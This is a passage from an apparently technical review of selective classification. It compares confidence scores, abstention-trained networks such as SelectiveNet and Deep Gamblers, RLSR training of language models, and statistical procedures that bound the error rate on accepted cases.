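Rescaling so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1 corrects for this. The larger model made fewer errors but was no better at ranking them below correct answers. Both models score 0.35 on ARC-Challenge after rescaling, and on MMLU the smaller model scores 0.35 and the larger 0.37.

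### Ensembles and calibration on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot also compared four ways of getting a score on CIFAR-100, averaging each result over five training runs. *Self-adaptive training* gradually mixes the network's own predictions into the training labels, which reduces the influence of labels that look wrong. The ensemble had five members. For a small convolutional network, the results were:

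| Method | Excess AURC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| Softmax response with temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 |

The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and observed accuracy, measured in bins. Temperature scaling removed almost all of it but hardly changed the ranking. The ensemble reduced the excess AURC by about a quarter. It also lowered the excess AURC from 0.033 to 0.026 with ResNet-18, a larger network, and from 0.031 to 0.026 with a wide 50-layer network.

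These figures are good evidence that calibration and ranking are separate in practice. They are weaker evidence of how much ensembles improve ranking, because averaging five networks usually also reduces the number of errors, which lowers excess AURC.

In a second experiment, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its internal features, much as ConfidNet does, and compared its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the predictor's advantage over the softmax response grew during training, with or without temperature scaling, so the features contained information about errors that the softmax response did not. The advantage stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, it was small only for the ensemble.

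Better calibration alone can lower a predictor's squared error, so the ensemble's advantage on that measure is not direct evidence of better ranking. But temperature scaling should have removed most of the calibration benefit, and the advantage persisted. An ensemble is therefore the best-supported choice for image classifiers when the extra computation is acceptable. The logit margin is worth testing first because it needs no extra computation.

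### Four kinds of score for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter works like a softmax response. For longer answers, the product of the token probabilities penalises length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while two tokens at 0.7 have 0.49. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks the ten-token answer higher. Even then, the score partly depends on how predictable the wording is, so an answer may score low because there are many equally good ways to phrase it.

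*Stated confidence* is a number that the model writes after its answer when the prompt asks for one. It needs only one response, but models tend to repeat a few high values, so many answers tie. *Agreement among samples* is the share of several independently drawn responses that give the same answer. Differences in wording don't affect it if the comparison ignores them, but eight responses allow at most eight levels of confidence, and an error that the model makes every time gets the highest one. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer is wrong.

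### Training a model to rank its own answers

Luo and colleagues trained language models directly for selective prediction. Their method, RLSR, uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to generate answers that earn high rewards. The model answers each of 48 questions 32 times, and RLSR ranks all 1,536 answers by the model's stated confidence. An answer's rank determines the size of its reward, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong.

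The reward takes its weights from AURC, in which an error that enters at coverage $c_0$ has a weight of about $\ln(1/c_0)$. An answer gains its weight in points if it is right and loses it if it is wrong. With 1,536 answers, the weight is 7.9 for the most confident answer, 0.7 for one in the middle, and less than 0.001 for the least confident. An answer with weight $w$ and probability $p$ of being right earns $w(2p-1)$ on average, so for a fixed set of answers, the expected total is highest when the answers most likely to be right get the largest weights. The reward depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it gives no incentive to make them match the observed accuracy.

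One experiment compared RLSR with training that rewards only correct answers, and with training that also penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, to encourage calibration. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and the training data came from HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. On two sets of HotPotQA questions held out from training, the average AURC was 0.60 before this training, 0.56 after training for correctness, 0.51 after training for correctness and calibration, and 0.44 with RLSR. The model trained with the calibration reward had the lowest calibration error, at 0.05 against 0.24 for RLSR, but it ranked its answers less well than the RLSR model did.

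On questions that all three trained models answered correctly or all answered wrongly, the model trained only for correctness had an average stated confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong. The averages were 0.45 and 0.39 for the model trained with the calibration reward, and 0.89 and 0.52 for the model trained with RLSR. Because the models have the same accuracy on these questions, this comparison shows more directly than AURC that RLSR improved the confidence score.

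RLSR's advantage was smaller or reversed in some other tests. When Luo and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and repeated the HotPotQA evaluation five times, the gap in AURC between RLSR and the calibration reward shrank from 0.07 to 0.03. On four other question sets, the gap was 0.04 when the original language model graded the answers, but 0.02 and 0.01 with two other graders. After training on mathematics problems, RLSR was better on average but worse on MATH-500, a set of competition problems (0.36 against 0.33 for the calibration reward).

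Their medical test shows how far stated confidence still is from practical use. They asked for 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and chose each threshold on separate validation questions. RLSR answered 3.0% of the test questions and got 30 of 38 right (78.9%). The model with the calibration reward answered 1.4% and got 13 of 18 right (72.2%). These are too few answers to show which method is better.

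### Agreement against stated confidence

The choice of score made a larger difference than the choice of training. Luo and colleagues repeated the HotPotQA comparison with two other scores, and trained the calibration and RLSR models again for each. The AURCs on HotPotQA were:

| Training | Stated confidence | Average log-probability | Agreement among 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
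| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

RLSR has the lowest or joint lowest AURC in every column. But the model trained only for correctness has an AURC of 0.37 when agreement is the confidence score, which is better than RLSR with stated confidence. Combining RLSR with agreement lowers the AURC only to 0.35. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, agreement gave an AURC of 0.38 without RLSR and 0.37 with it, while RLSR with stated confidence gave 0.41.

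Measuring agreement takes eight responses per question, so a user who can generate that many has little reason to retrain the model for selection. RLSR is more useful when the user has time for only one. It also produces a number the model can show the reader, though it is not well calibrated.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Probes also need only one pass through the model, but they require labelled examples. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) built one that tracks how an answer forms from layer to layer. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a running total. The probe measures, for example, how large each addition is, whether it points the same way as the previous one, and whether it opposes the total so far. A logistic regression then combines these measurements with the probability of the chosen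 answer to estimate the chance of error.

They tested nine open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters on five tasks, each with 10,000 four-option questions. The probe had a lower AURC than the token probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The improvement varied greatly by task. On a summarisation task, the probe reduced the AURC of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.422 to 0.211, and that of every other model by at least 0.096. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, no model improved by as much as 0.01, and three became slightly worse. On MMLU, the AURC of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.073 to 0.053, while that of Qwen2.5-14B barely changed.

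Token probability seems to be a good score on some tasks and a very poor one on others, so a single benchmark is weak evidence of its quality. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on about 8,000 labelled questions from the same task, while token probability used no labels. A simpler correction fitted to the same labels, such as a separate threshold for each answer letter, might have recovered part of the gain. These results may not hold for users who have no labelled examples from their own task.

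Agreement among samples has the strongest support for free-form answers, and probes look promising for multiple-choice tasks with plenty of labelled data. Eusebi and colleagues did not compare their probe with agreement, and Luo and colleagues did not test a probe, so their experiments don't show which would rank errors better on the same model. Both also used open models far weaker than the best models of 2026, on which the order of the scores could be different.

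## Does training a network to abstain beat thresholding its confidence?

Most of the scores compared so far come from a model that was trained to answer every case and given a threshold afterwards. Some researchers instead let the network skip cases during training. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) compare this to an exam on ten topics in which each student answers only five questions. A student who revises only the five easiest topics should do better on them than one who has to revise all ten. Likewise, a network that will answer only 70% of its cases might do better by specialising in those.

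### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet is an ordinary network that ends in three parts, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. The prediction head outputs the class probabilities. The selection head outputs a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if $g(x)$ is above 0.5. The auxiliary head learns the same task as the prediction head but is used only during training.

The designer chooses a target coverage $c$ before training. Let $\ell_i$ be the prediction head's cross-entropy loss on training example $i$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label, and let $\hat\phi$ be the average of $g$ over the $n$ training examples. The selective loss is

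$$L_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\hat\phi} + \lambda \max(0,\; c - \hat\phi)^2.$$

The first term is the selective risk, where $g$ can accept an example partially. The network could lower this term by accepting only a few easy images, so the second term penalises coverage below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda$ to 32. If the target is 70%, a coverage of 60% adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32 to the loss, but a coverage of 69% adds only 0.003.

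Apart from the penalty, minimising this loss raises $g$ on examples that the network predicts better than the average accepted example, and lowers it on the rest. But $g$ also determines how much each example counts in training the prediction head. Early in training this can become circular, because an example that looks hard gets a low $g$, so the network learns little from it and it stays hard. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that without the auxiliary head, the network would concentrate on a fraction $c$ of the examples before it had learned accurate low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong ones. The auxiliary loss counts every example equally and makes up half of the total:

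$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{sel}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{aux}}.$$

(The example they give in support is that the network does badly when the selective loss has very little weight. That is a reason to keep the selective loss, not the auxiliary one.)

The trained network doesn't reach its target coverage exactly. On CIFAR-10, a network with a target of 70% accepted 77.3% of the test images. Softmax response did worse with a threshold chosen on the training images, accepting only 60.2%, presumably because networks are more confident on images they have already seen. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore discard the 0.5 cut-off and set a percentile threshold on held-out images instead. These images need no labels, since coverage depends only on how many cases pass. With $n$ of them, the true coverage is within

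$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the target with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 5,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 1.9 percentage points.

In 2019, SelectiveNet had the best published results on CIFAR-10. Using a version of VGG-16, by then an old convolutional network, it had a selective risk of 0.86% at 80% coverage, against 1.05% for softmax response. At 70% coverage, the risks were 0.32% and 0.42%. On the 10,000-image test set, that means about 69 errors instead of 84 at 80% coverage, and 22 instead of 29 at 70%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the two methods were level at 95% coverage, and SelectiveNet had the lower risk at 80% (0.53% against 0.61%).

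Under the exam analogy, a network trained for a given coverage should do best at that coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this by training five networks for different coverages, then adjusting each network's threshold to reach all five coverages. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a risk of 0.79%, slightly below the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. At 70% coverage, its risk was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70%. Specialisation seems to help only when the training and test coverages are far apart, so it is unlikely to explain much of SelectiveNet's advantage.

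SelectiveNet also works for regression, where the network predicts a number and has no softmax layer to threshold. On a small concrete-strength data set, its mean squared error at 80% coverage was 30.5, compared with 35.5 for Monte Carlo dropout.

### An extra class for abstention

Another approach adds an "abstain" class to the network's outputs. No training example belongs to this class, so the loss has to reward the network for using it.

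Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, took theirs from betting on horses. Each class is a horse, and the network divides its money among the horses according to its output probabilities. A bet on the winner pays $o$ times the stake, and money on the abstention class $p_{\text{abs}}$ is simply kept. The loss for an example with true label $y$ is

$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abs}}}{o}\right),$$

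and minimising it is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the gambler's wealth. The payoff $o$ must lie between 1 and the number of classes. A higher payoff encourages the network to bet.

With two classes, this is closely related to Chow's rule. Suppose $o = 1.25$. A bet then gains money on average only if the horse has more than a 1/1.25 = 80% chance of winning, so the ideal gambler keeps everything below 80%. Chow's rule gives the same cut-off for $d = 0.2$. Above 80%, the ideal gambler keeps less as the chance of winning rises, keeping half the money at 90% and none at 100%.

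With more classes, the ideal abstention output can put cases in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10 had a payoff of 2.2. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes and zero for the other eight. A gambler who splits the money equally between the two gets back 1.1 times the stake whichever wins, so there is no reason to keep any. If another image has one class at 0.70 and three at 0.10, the best strategy is to bet 45% on the most likely class and keep 55%. A threshold on the abstention output would therefore reject the second image first, although the network is less likely to be wrong about it.

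This may matter less than it seems, because Liu and colleagues do not regard the abstention output as the core of their method. They point out that one can calculate the best abstention output from the class probabilities without training a network. They think the loss helps because it leads the network to learn internal features that separate the classes more widely.

Unlike SelectiveNet, the method needs only one trained network to cover all coverage levels. However, it can be hard to train. On CIFAR-10, networks with a payoff below 6.3 learned to abstain on every input unless they were first trained with the ordinary loss for 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

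In Deep Gamblers, the payoff is the same for every example. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, instead let the network's training history decide which examples it should learn to abstain on. They designed the method for data with wrong labels. After an initial period of ordinary training, each example's target $t$ moves a little towards the network's own prediction $p$ at every epoch:

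$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1\,p.$$

After 20 such updates, the original label has 12% of the weight. When Huang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the final targets favoured the correct class for 94.6% of the images. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that the initial delay lets the network learn the ordinary task before learning to abstain.

For selective classification, Huang and colleagues add the abstention class and use the loss

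$$-\big[t_y \log p_y + (1 - t_y)\log p_{\text{abs}}\big],$$

where $t_y$ is the current target for the example's label. If the network has consistently agreed with the label, $t_y$ is near 1 and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy. If $t_y$ has fallen to 0.3, the loss is lowest when the network puts a probability of 0.3 on the label and 0.7 on abstaining.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with these selective risks in per cent:

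| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The newer methods look clearly better at 80% and 90% coverage, but they also make about 10% fewer errors before rejecting anything, so part of their advantage is ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and chose their payoff partly by validation accuracy. Huang and colleagues copied the other methods' results from earlier papers rather than training every network themselves, so differences in training may also have contributed. SelectiveNet's entry at full coverage is the same as softmax response's, so the table can't show whether SelectiveNet was also a more accurate classifier.

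### Ignoring the trained selection output

These results don't show whether the gain comes from the new selection output or from the trained network. Feng and others tested this in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023) by keeping the trained networks but selecting cases by the networks' softmax response. This lowered the selective risk on every data set and at every coverage they tried, without extra computation.

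The test compares three systems: an ordinary network scored by softmax response, a network trained to abstain and scored by its own selection output, and the same trained network scored by softmax response. The third performed best in Feng's results. It differs from the second only in the score, so softmax response was a better score than the selection output for that network. Any advantage over the ordinary network, which also uses softmax response, must come from how training changed the classifier. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' view that their loss mainly improves the internal features.

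Training with an abstention loss may still be useful. SelectiveNet's selection head, for example, affects the shared layers during training even if it isn't used afterwards. The swap can't show whether the training made the classifier more accurate or improved the ranking given by its softmax response. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* for judging selection separately from accuracy, which would help to distinguish these two effects.

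Feng and others also suspected that an abstention class makes a network overfit to easier examples. They added a penalty on the average entropy of the output probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The penalty therefore encourages the network to make confident predictions.

### A benchmark of 18 methods

All the papers that introduced these methods tested them on a few data sets, mostly of images. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 data sets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data. The methods included SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training, each with and without Feng's two changes, as well as Deep Gamblers, softmax response, ConfidNet and ensembles of ten networks.

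Pugnana and colleagues used the same network design for every method within each data set. They tuned the settings for the main methods with 20 trials each and reused those settings for related methods. They trained on 60% of the data, used 10% to set thresholds and 10% for tuning, and tested on the remaining 20% at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. They resampled each test set 100 times to estimate the uncertainty.

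Since some data sets are much harder than others, they divided each method's selective risk by that of a trivial classifier that always predicts the most common class. A value of 0 means no errors, and 1 means no better than the trivial classifier. The averages for some of the best and worst methods were:

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
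|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with average softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network with softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Regression on the classifier's loss | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The regression method trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each case. It trains the classifier on only half of the data, which may partly explain its poor result.

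Plain softmax response came second on both two-class and multi-class problems. On two-class problems, it did about as well as the ensemble while needing a tenth of the training. On multi-class problems, the ensemble's error was about 8% lower at both 99% and 70% coverage. If the ensemble were much better at ranking its errors, its advantage should have grown as coverage fell, so most of this gain probably comes from better accuracy.

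Deep Gamblers had strong results on CIFAR-10 but was among the worst methods on two-class problems. Its relative error was 0.615 at 99% coverage, so its classifier was weak before it had rejected many cases. Rejection also helped it less, with a relative error of 0.564 at 70% coverage.

Pugnana and colleagues ranked the methods and tested whether such differences were more than chance. They used the Friedman test to check whether all the average ranks could be equal, and the Nemenyi test to find which pairs of methods differed. The ensemble with softmax response always had the best average rank, but the top group contained between 8 and 14 methods, depending on the coverage and the type of problem, with no significant differences among them. Pugnana and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly the best.

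The methods may still differ in quality, because the Nemenyi test could easily miss a small but real improvement. With 18 methods and 44 data sets, each counted once, it detects a difference only if two average ranks are at least about four places apart. Even so, training to abstain is unlikely to bring a large and general advantage, because the benchmark would have shown one over plain softmax response.

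The results partly support Feng's proposal. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the top methods in at least one comparison when it used its own selection output, but never when it used softmax response. With the entropy penalty added, however, it was significantly worse at least once with each score. Self-adaptive training never was, whichever score it used. The score also mattered for the ensembles. Choosing cases by the average softmax response gave the best rank throughout, but choosing them by the entropy of the networks' outputs was significantly worse at least once.

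In their benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues trained each method on only one split of the data, and resampling the test set can't show how much the results would change with another training run. They used only one network design per data set and included no text data. SelectiveNet may have been at a slight disadvantage because they tuned it for only three of the seven coverages.

Rabanser and Papernot also found that, on CIFAR-100, self-adaptive training improved on softmax response much less than an ensemble did. A special training loss is therefore worth using for a new image or table classifier only if, on the user's own data, it beats plain softmax response, or an ensemble if the budget allows one.

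One exception is training under differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's record. Each additional training run on the same records weakens this protection. Rabanser and colleagues calculate that to keep the same overall guarantee, each network in an ensemble of $M$ needs a privacy limit about $\sqrt{M}$ times as strict, which makes it less accurate. SelectiveNet has the same problem if it needs a new run for each coverage level. Softmax response, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training need only one run. So does the method that compares checkpoints, which gave the best results in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments with differential privacy.

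### Coverage, rare classes and unfamiliar inputs

If a hospital plans for its staff to read 30% of scans, the model must accept the other 70%. Pugnana and colleagues counted how often each method's coverage on the test set fell short of its target. With no tolerance, methods met the target between about 40% and 57% of the time on two-class problems. This is roughly as expected, since a threshold estimated from a sample is about equally likely to be slightly too high or too low. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, all but two methods met every target on problems with more classes. Shortfalls above 10 points were rare. Setting the threshold on held-out data therefore works well for nearly all the methods, and SelectiveNet doesn't need its coverage penalty to meet its coverage target.

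The methods differed much more in which cases they rejected. On seven two-class data sets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases, Pugnana and colleagues divided the rarer class's share of the accepted cases by its share of all cases. This ratio is 1 if a method rejects both classes at the same rate, and below 1 if it rejects the rarer class at a higher rate. At 70% coverage, the ratio averaged 0.375 for SelectiveNet and 0.413 for Deep Gamblers, and it was below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods.

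SelectiveNet therefore accepted only about 26% (0.70 × 0.375) of the rare cases. It would have accepted 81% of the common cases if the rare class made up 20% of the total. A bank using such a system would send most of its likely defaulters to a banker, and the system would handle mainly safe applicants.

Chow's rule can produce the same pattern even with perfect probabilities, if the rare cases are harder to recognise. This pattern is a fault only if the user needs the machine to handle both classes, or if missing a rare case is worse than a false alarm. Two methods in the benchmark, AUCROSS and PLUGINAUC, avoid it by rejecting cases whose score for the rare class lies between two bounds. Their values at 70% coverage were 1.00 and 1.05. PLUGINAUC had a significantly higher error rate than the top methods in at least one comparison, but AUCROSS did not.

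Finally, Pugnana and colleagues gave the image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, which a good selection function should always reject. No method rejected them all on every data set. The ensemble that used the entropy of its outputs accepted the fewest, 15% at a target coverage of 70% and 46% at a target of 99%. With average softmax response, which was better at avoiding errors on ordinary images, the ensemble accepted 22% and 70%.

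The results also varied greatly between data sets. On the house numbers, most methods rejected nearly all the random images at the lower target coverages, but on a set of microscope images of tissue, most accepted nearly all the random images at every target. A threshold that rejects 30% of ordinary images doesn't limit how many unfamiliar ones are accepted, because their scores can fall anywhere.

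## What can be guaranteed about the error rate on accepted cases?

The error rate measured on held-out cases is only an estimate, and the true rate may be higher. Some users need a limit on the true rate that holds at least with high probability. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the strictest limit, under which a classifier never makes an error on the cases it accepts.

### Answering only where all consistent rules agree

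El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the labels contain no noise and that some rule in the family the learner searches labels every case correctly. The learner isn't given this rule, but it can discard every rule that mislabels a training example, and the correct rule always remains. The classifier then answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree on its label. Because the correct rule is one of them, the answer must be right.

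Suppose a patient is ill exactly when a blood reading is above some unknown cut-off. In the training data, the highest reading of a healthy patient is 4.1 and the lowest of an ill patient is 4.6. Every cut-off between the two fits the data, so the classifier defers patients with readings in this gap and answers the rest. With 1,000 training patients and a cut-off that isn't near either extreme, about 0.2% of all patients fall in the gap on average.

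No other classifier that is guaranteed never to err can accept more cases, because if two surviving rules disagree on a case, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) therefore gives the best possible coverage as 1 minus the probability that the surviving rules disagree on a new case.

This coverage depends heavily on the family of rules. For a finite family of $|F|$ rules and $m$ training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

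$$\phi \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,O\big(|F| + \ln(1/\delta)\big).$$

The training set must therefore be large compared with the number of rules. For a classifier that answers every case, the corresponding bound on the error rate grows only with $\ln |F|$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 rules. Certainty requires much more training data than a low error rate does. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no general bound on coverage can be much better than theirs.

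With infinitely many rules, coverage can be zero. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle, each rule is a straight line with positive labels on one side and negative labels on the other, and every training example is negative. For any new point, one line separates it from all the training examples and another leaves it on the same side as them. Both lines fit the data, so the classifier must reject every new point, however many training examples there are.

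*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) cites a result that whether this can happen depends on the *star number* of the family of rules. This is the largest number of points such that, starting from one rule in the family, switching to another can change the label of any single point and no other. It is 2 for cut-offs on a line and infinite for lines in a plane. If the star number is finite, the share of cases rejected falls towards zero as training examples accumulate, whatever the distribution of inputs, but some distributions prevent this if it is infinite.

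The circle is an unusually bad distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the coverage of linear rules approaches 100% as the training set grows if the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions. Testing each case also takes little computation. The learner adds the new case to the training set as a positive, then as a negative, and rejects it if a linear rule can separate the classes both times.

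### Why noise breaks the argument

A single wrong label can make the classifier confidently wrong. Suppose the true cut-off is 4.3, but the records list an ill patient with a reading of 4.8 as healthy. If every other ill patient in the data has a reading above 4.9, all surviving cut-offs lie above 4.8, and the classifier calls everyone between 4.3 and 4.8 healthy. If some other ill patient has a reading below 4.8, no cut-off fits the data. When identical inputs have different labels, as with the smudged digit, even the best rule is sometimes wrong.

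Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, therefore ask for less. On every accepted case, their classifier should give the same answer as the best rule in the family. It keeps all rules whose training error is close to the lowest one found, and answers only where they agree. To make sure that the best rule is among them with high probability, it allows a margin of

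$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2em/d) + \ln(8/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is.

For cut-offs on a line, $d = 1$. With 10,000 training patients and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 21 percentage points. If half the patients are ill and the labels happen to contain no noise, the classifier keeps every cut-off with at most 21% of patients between it and the true one, so it defers about 41% of patients. The noise-free method would defer 0.02%. The margin has to work for every distribution, so a smaller one may often be enough in practice.

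Searching all the low-error rules is usually infeasible, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate the method with support vector machines. On medical data sets, this did better than rejecting the cases nearest the decision boundary. But agreement with the best rule does not limit the error rate. If the best rule is wrong on 20% of the accepted cases, the classifier is too.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

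Two years later, Geifman and El-Yaniv bounded selective risk itself, with no assumptions about noise or the family of rules. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, takes a trained classifier and any confidence score and uses new labelled examples to choose the threshold.

Consider first a threshold that the user has fixed in advance. Suppose it accepts $n$ of the labelled examples and the classifier gets $k$ of these wrong. If the true selective risk is $R$, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $R$. The bound $b$ is the risk at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$:

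$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The true risk exceeds $b$ with probability at most $\delta$. With no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n = \delta$, so $b = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$.

The user wants the loosest threshold whose bound is below a target $r^*$. The procedure looks for it by binary search:

1. Sort the $m$ labelled examples by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
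2. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them, and compute $b$ with $\delta/\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
3. If $b$ is below the target, try a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one.
4. Stop after $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps and return the last threshold with its bound.

With 5,000 examples, there are 13 steps. For $\delta = 0.001$, each step may fail with probability 0.001/13, or about 0.000077. If a threshold accepts 1,000 examples with no errors, the bound on the error rate is $1 - 0.000077^{1/1000}$, or about 0.94%. Without the division by 13, it would be about 0.69%.

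These figures also show that guaranteeing an error rate of 1% requires at least 943 accepted examples, even if the classifier gets all of them right. A target of 0.1% requires about 9,500, so 5,000 examples cannot be enough.

The procedure guarantees the bound it returns, but that bound may exceed the target error rate because the last threshold tried may be one that failed. A user who needs to meet the target should go back to the last threshold that passed.

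In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers, with $\delta = 0.001$ throughout. On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1%, the VGG-16 network accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those it accepted. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. With a target error rate of 2%, the ResNet-50 network accepted 59.4% of the images.

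The bounds they reported are tighter than their own formula gives, however. The number of errors at each chosen threshold follows from the published rates, up to rounding, and putting it into the formula gives the last column:

| Task | Target | Test coverage | Test risk | Reported bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | about 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% | 1.97% | about 3.1% |
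| ImageNet, five guesses | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% | 2.00% | about 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier made about 31 errors on 3,911 accepted examples. With that many errors, a bound of 0.99% would have a failure probability of roughly 12% even for a single threshold fixed in advance, far above the stated 0.1%. The test risk stayed below the reported bound for all 38 combinations of network, task and target, but these results come from only a few random splits of the data, so they can't confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

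### Does dividing δ by the number of steps suffice?

The proof also has a gap. Geifman and El-Yaniv apply the binomial bound to each threshold the search visits, with a failure probability of $\delta/13$, and add up the 13 probabilities. This treats every visited threshold as if the user had fixed it in advance, which is true only of the first. The second is a quarter or three quarters of the way through the sorted examples, depending on how many errors the first one let through. The last could be almost anywhere among the 5,000 positions.

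The same labels therefore determine both which thresholds the search tests and whether the one it selects passes. A correction that covers every possible search path has to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search could test, up to 5,000. In the example with no errors among 1,000 accepted cases, dividing by 5,000 raises the bound from 0.94% to 1.53%.

Dividing by 13 is enough under two extra conditions: the user lists the possible thresholds before seeing the labelled examples, and the true selective risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Call a threshold unsafe if its true risk is above the target. If a safe threshold fails, the search moves to stricter ones, which are all safe too. So the first unsafe threshold to pass can only lie on the path that moves to a looser threshold after each safe one and a stricter threshold after each unsafe one. This path doesn't depend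 on the labels and has at most 13 thresholds, so the total probability of a wrong pass is at most $\delta$.

Real classifiers may violate the second condition. The selective risk of EfficientNet-V2-XL, for example, rose again at low coverage.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing, a standard method in statistics, avoids the problem without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. Before seeing the labelled examples, the user lists the thresholds, usually from strict to loose, and then tests them in that order. Each test uses the full $\delta$. The user stops at the first threshold whose bound is above the target and keeps the one before it.

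The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes its test. Its position is unknown but was fixed before the labels were observed, so the ordinary binomial bound applies to it. It passes with probability at most $\delta$, and if it fails, the procedure stops before testing any other unsafe threshold.

Suppose that a user tests the five-band classifier on 1,000 labelled cases, with a target of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, and that the errors match their expected numbers:

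| Accepted bands | Errors | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 200 | 3.1% | pass |
| A and B | 12 of 400 | 4.8% | pass |
| A to C | 42 of 600 | 9.0% | pass |
| A to D | 102 of 800 | above 12.75% | fail |

The user keeps the threshold that accepts bands A to C. With exact probabilities, the machine could also have accepted 45% of band D, so one drawback of the guarantee is lower coverage.

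The order matters because one failure ends the test, even if a later threshold would have passed. Starting with a very strict threshold is risky because it may accept too few examples to pass. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a target of 1%, a threshold must accept at least 688 examples to pass, even if it makes no errors on them. The user can choose a starting threshold with separate tuning data.

### What exactly the guarantee promises

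A valid procedure of this kind ensures that

$$P\big(\text{it returns a threshold with selective risk above } r^*\big) \le \delta,$$

where the probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, meaning the labelled examples used to choose the threshold. If 1,000 hospitals each drew their own calibration set and used $\delta = 0.001$, on average at most one would get a threshold that misses the target. That hospital would have no way of knowing.

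The limit applies to the average over all accepted cases. In the five-band example, a limit of 9% covers bands A to C together, although 15% of the answers in band C are wrong. The limit also depends on future cases coming from the same population as the calibration set, so it can fail for particular groups or after a distribution shift.

A bound on the selective risk does not limit the errors in any particular batch. If the true selective risk is 1%, a batch of 100 accepted cases has a 26% chance of containing two or more errors.

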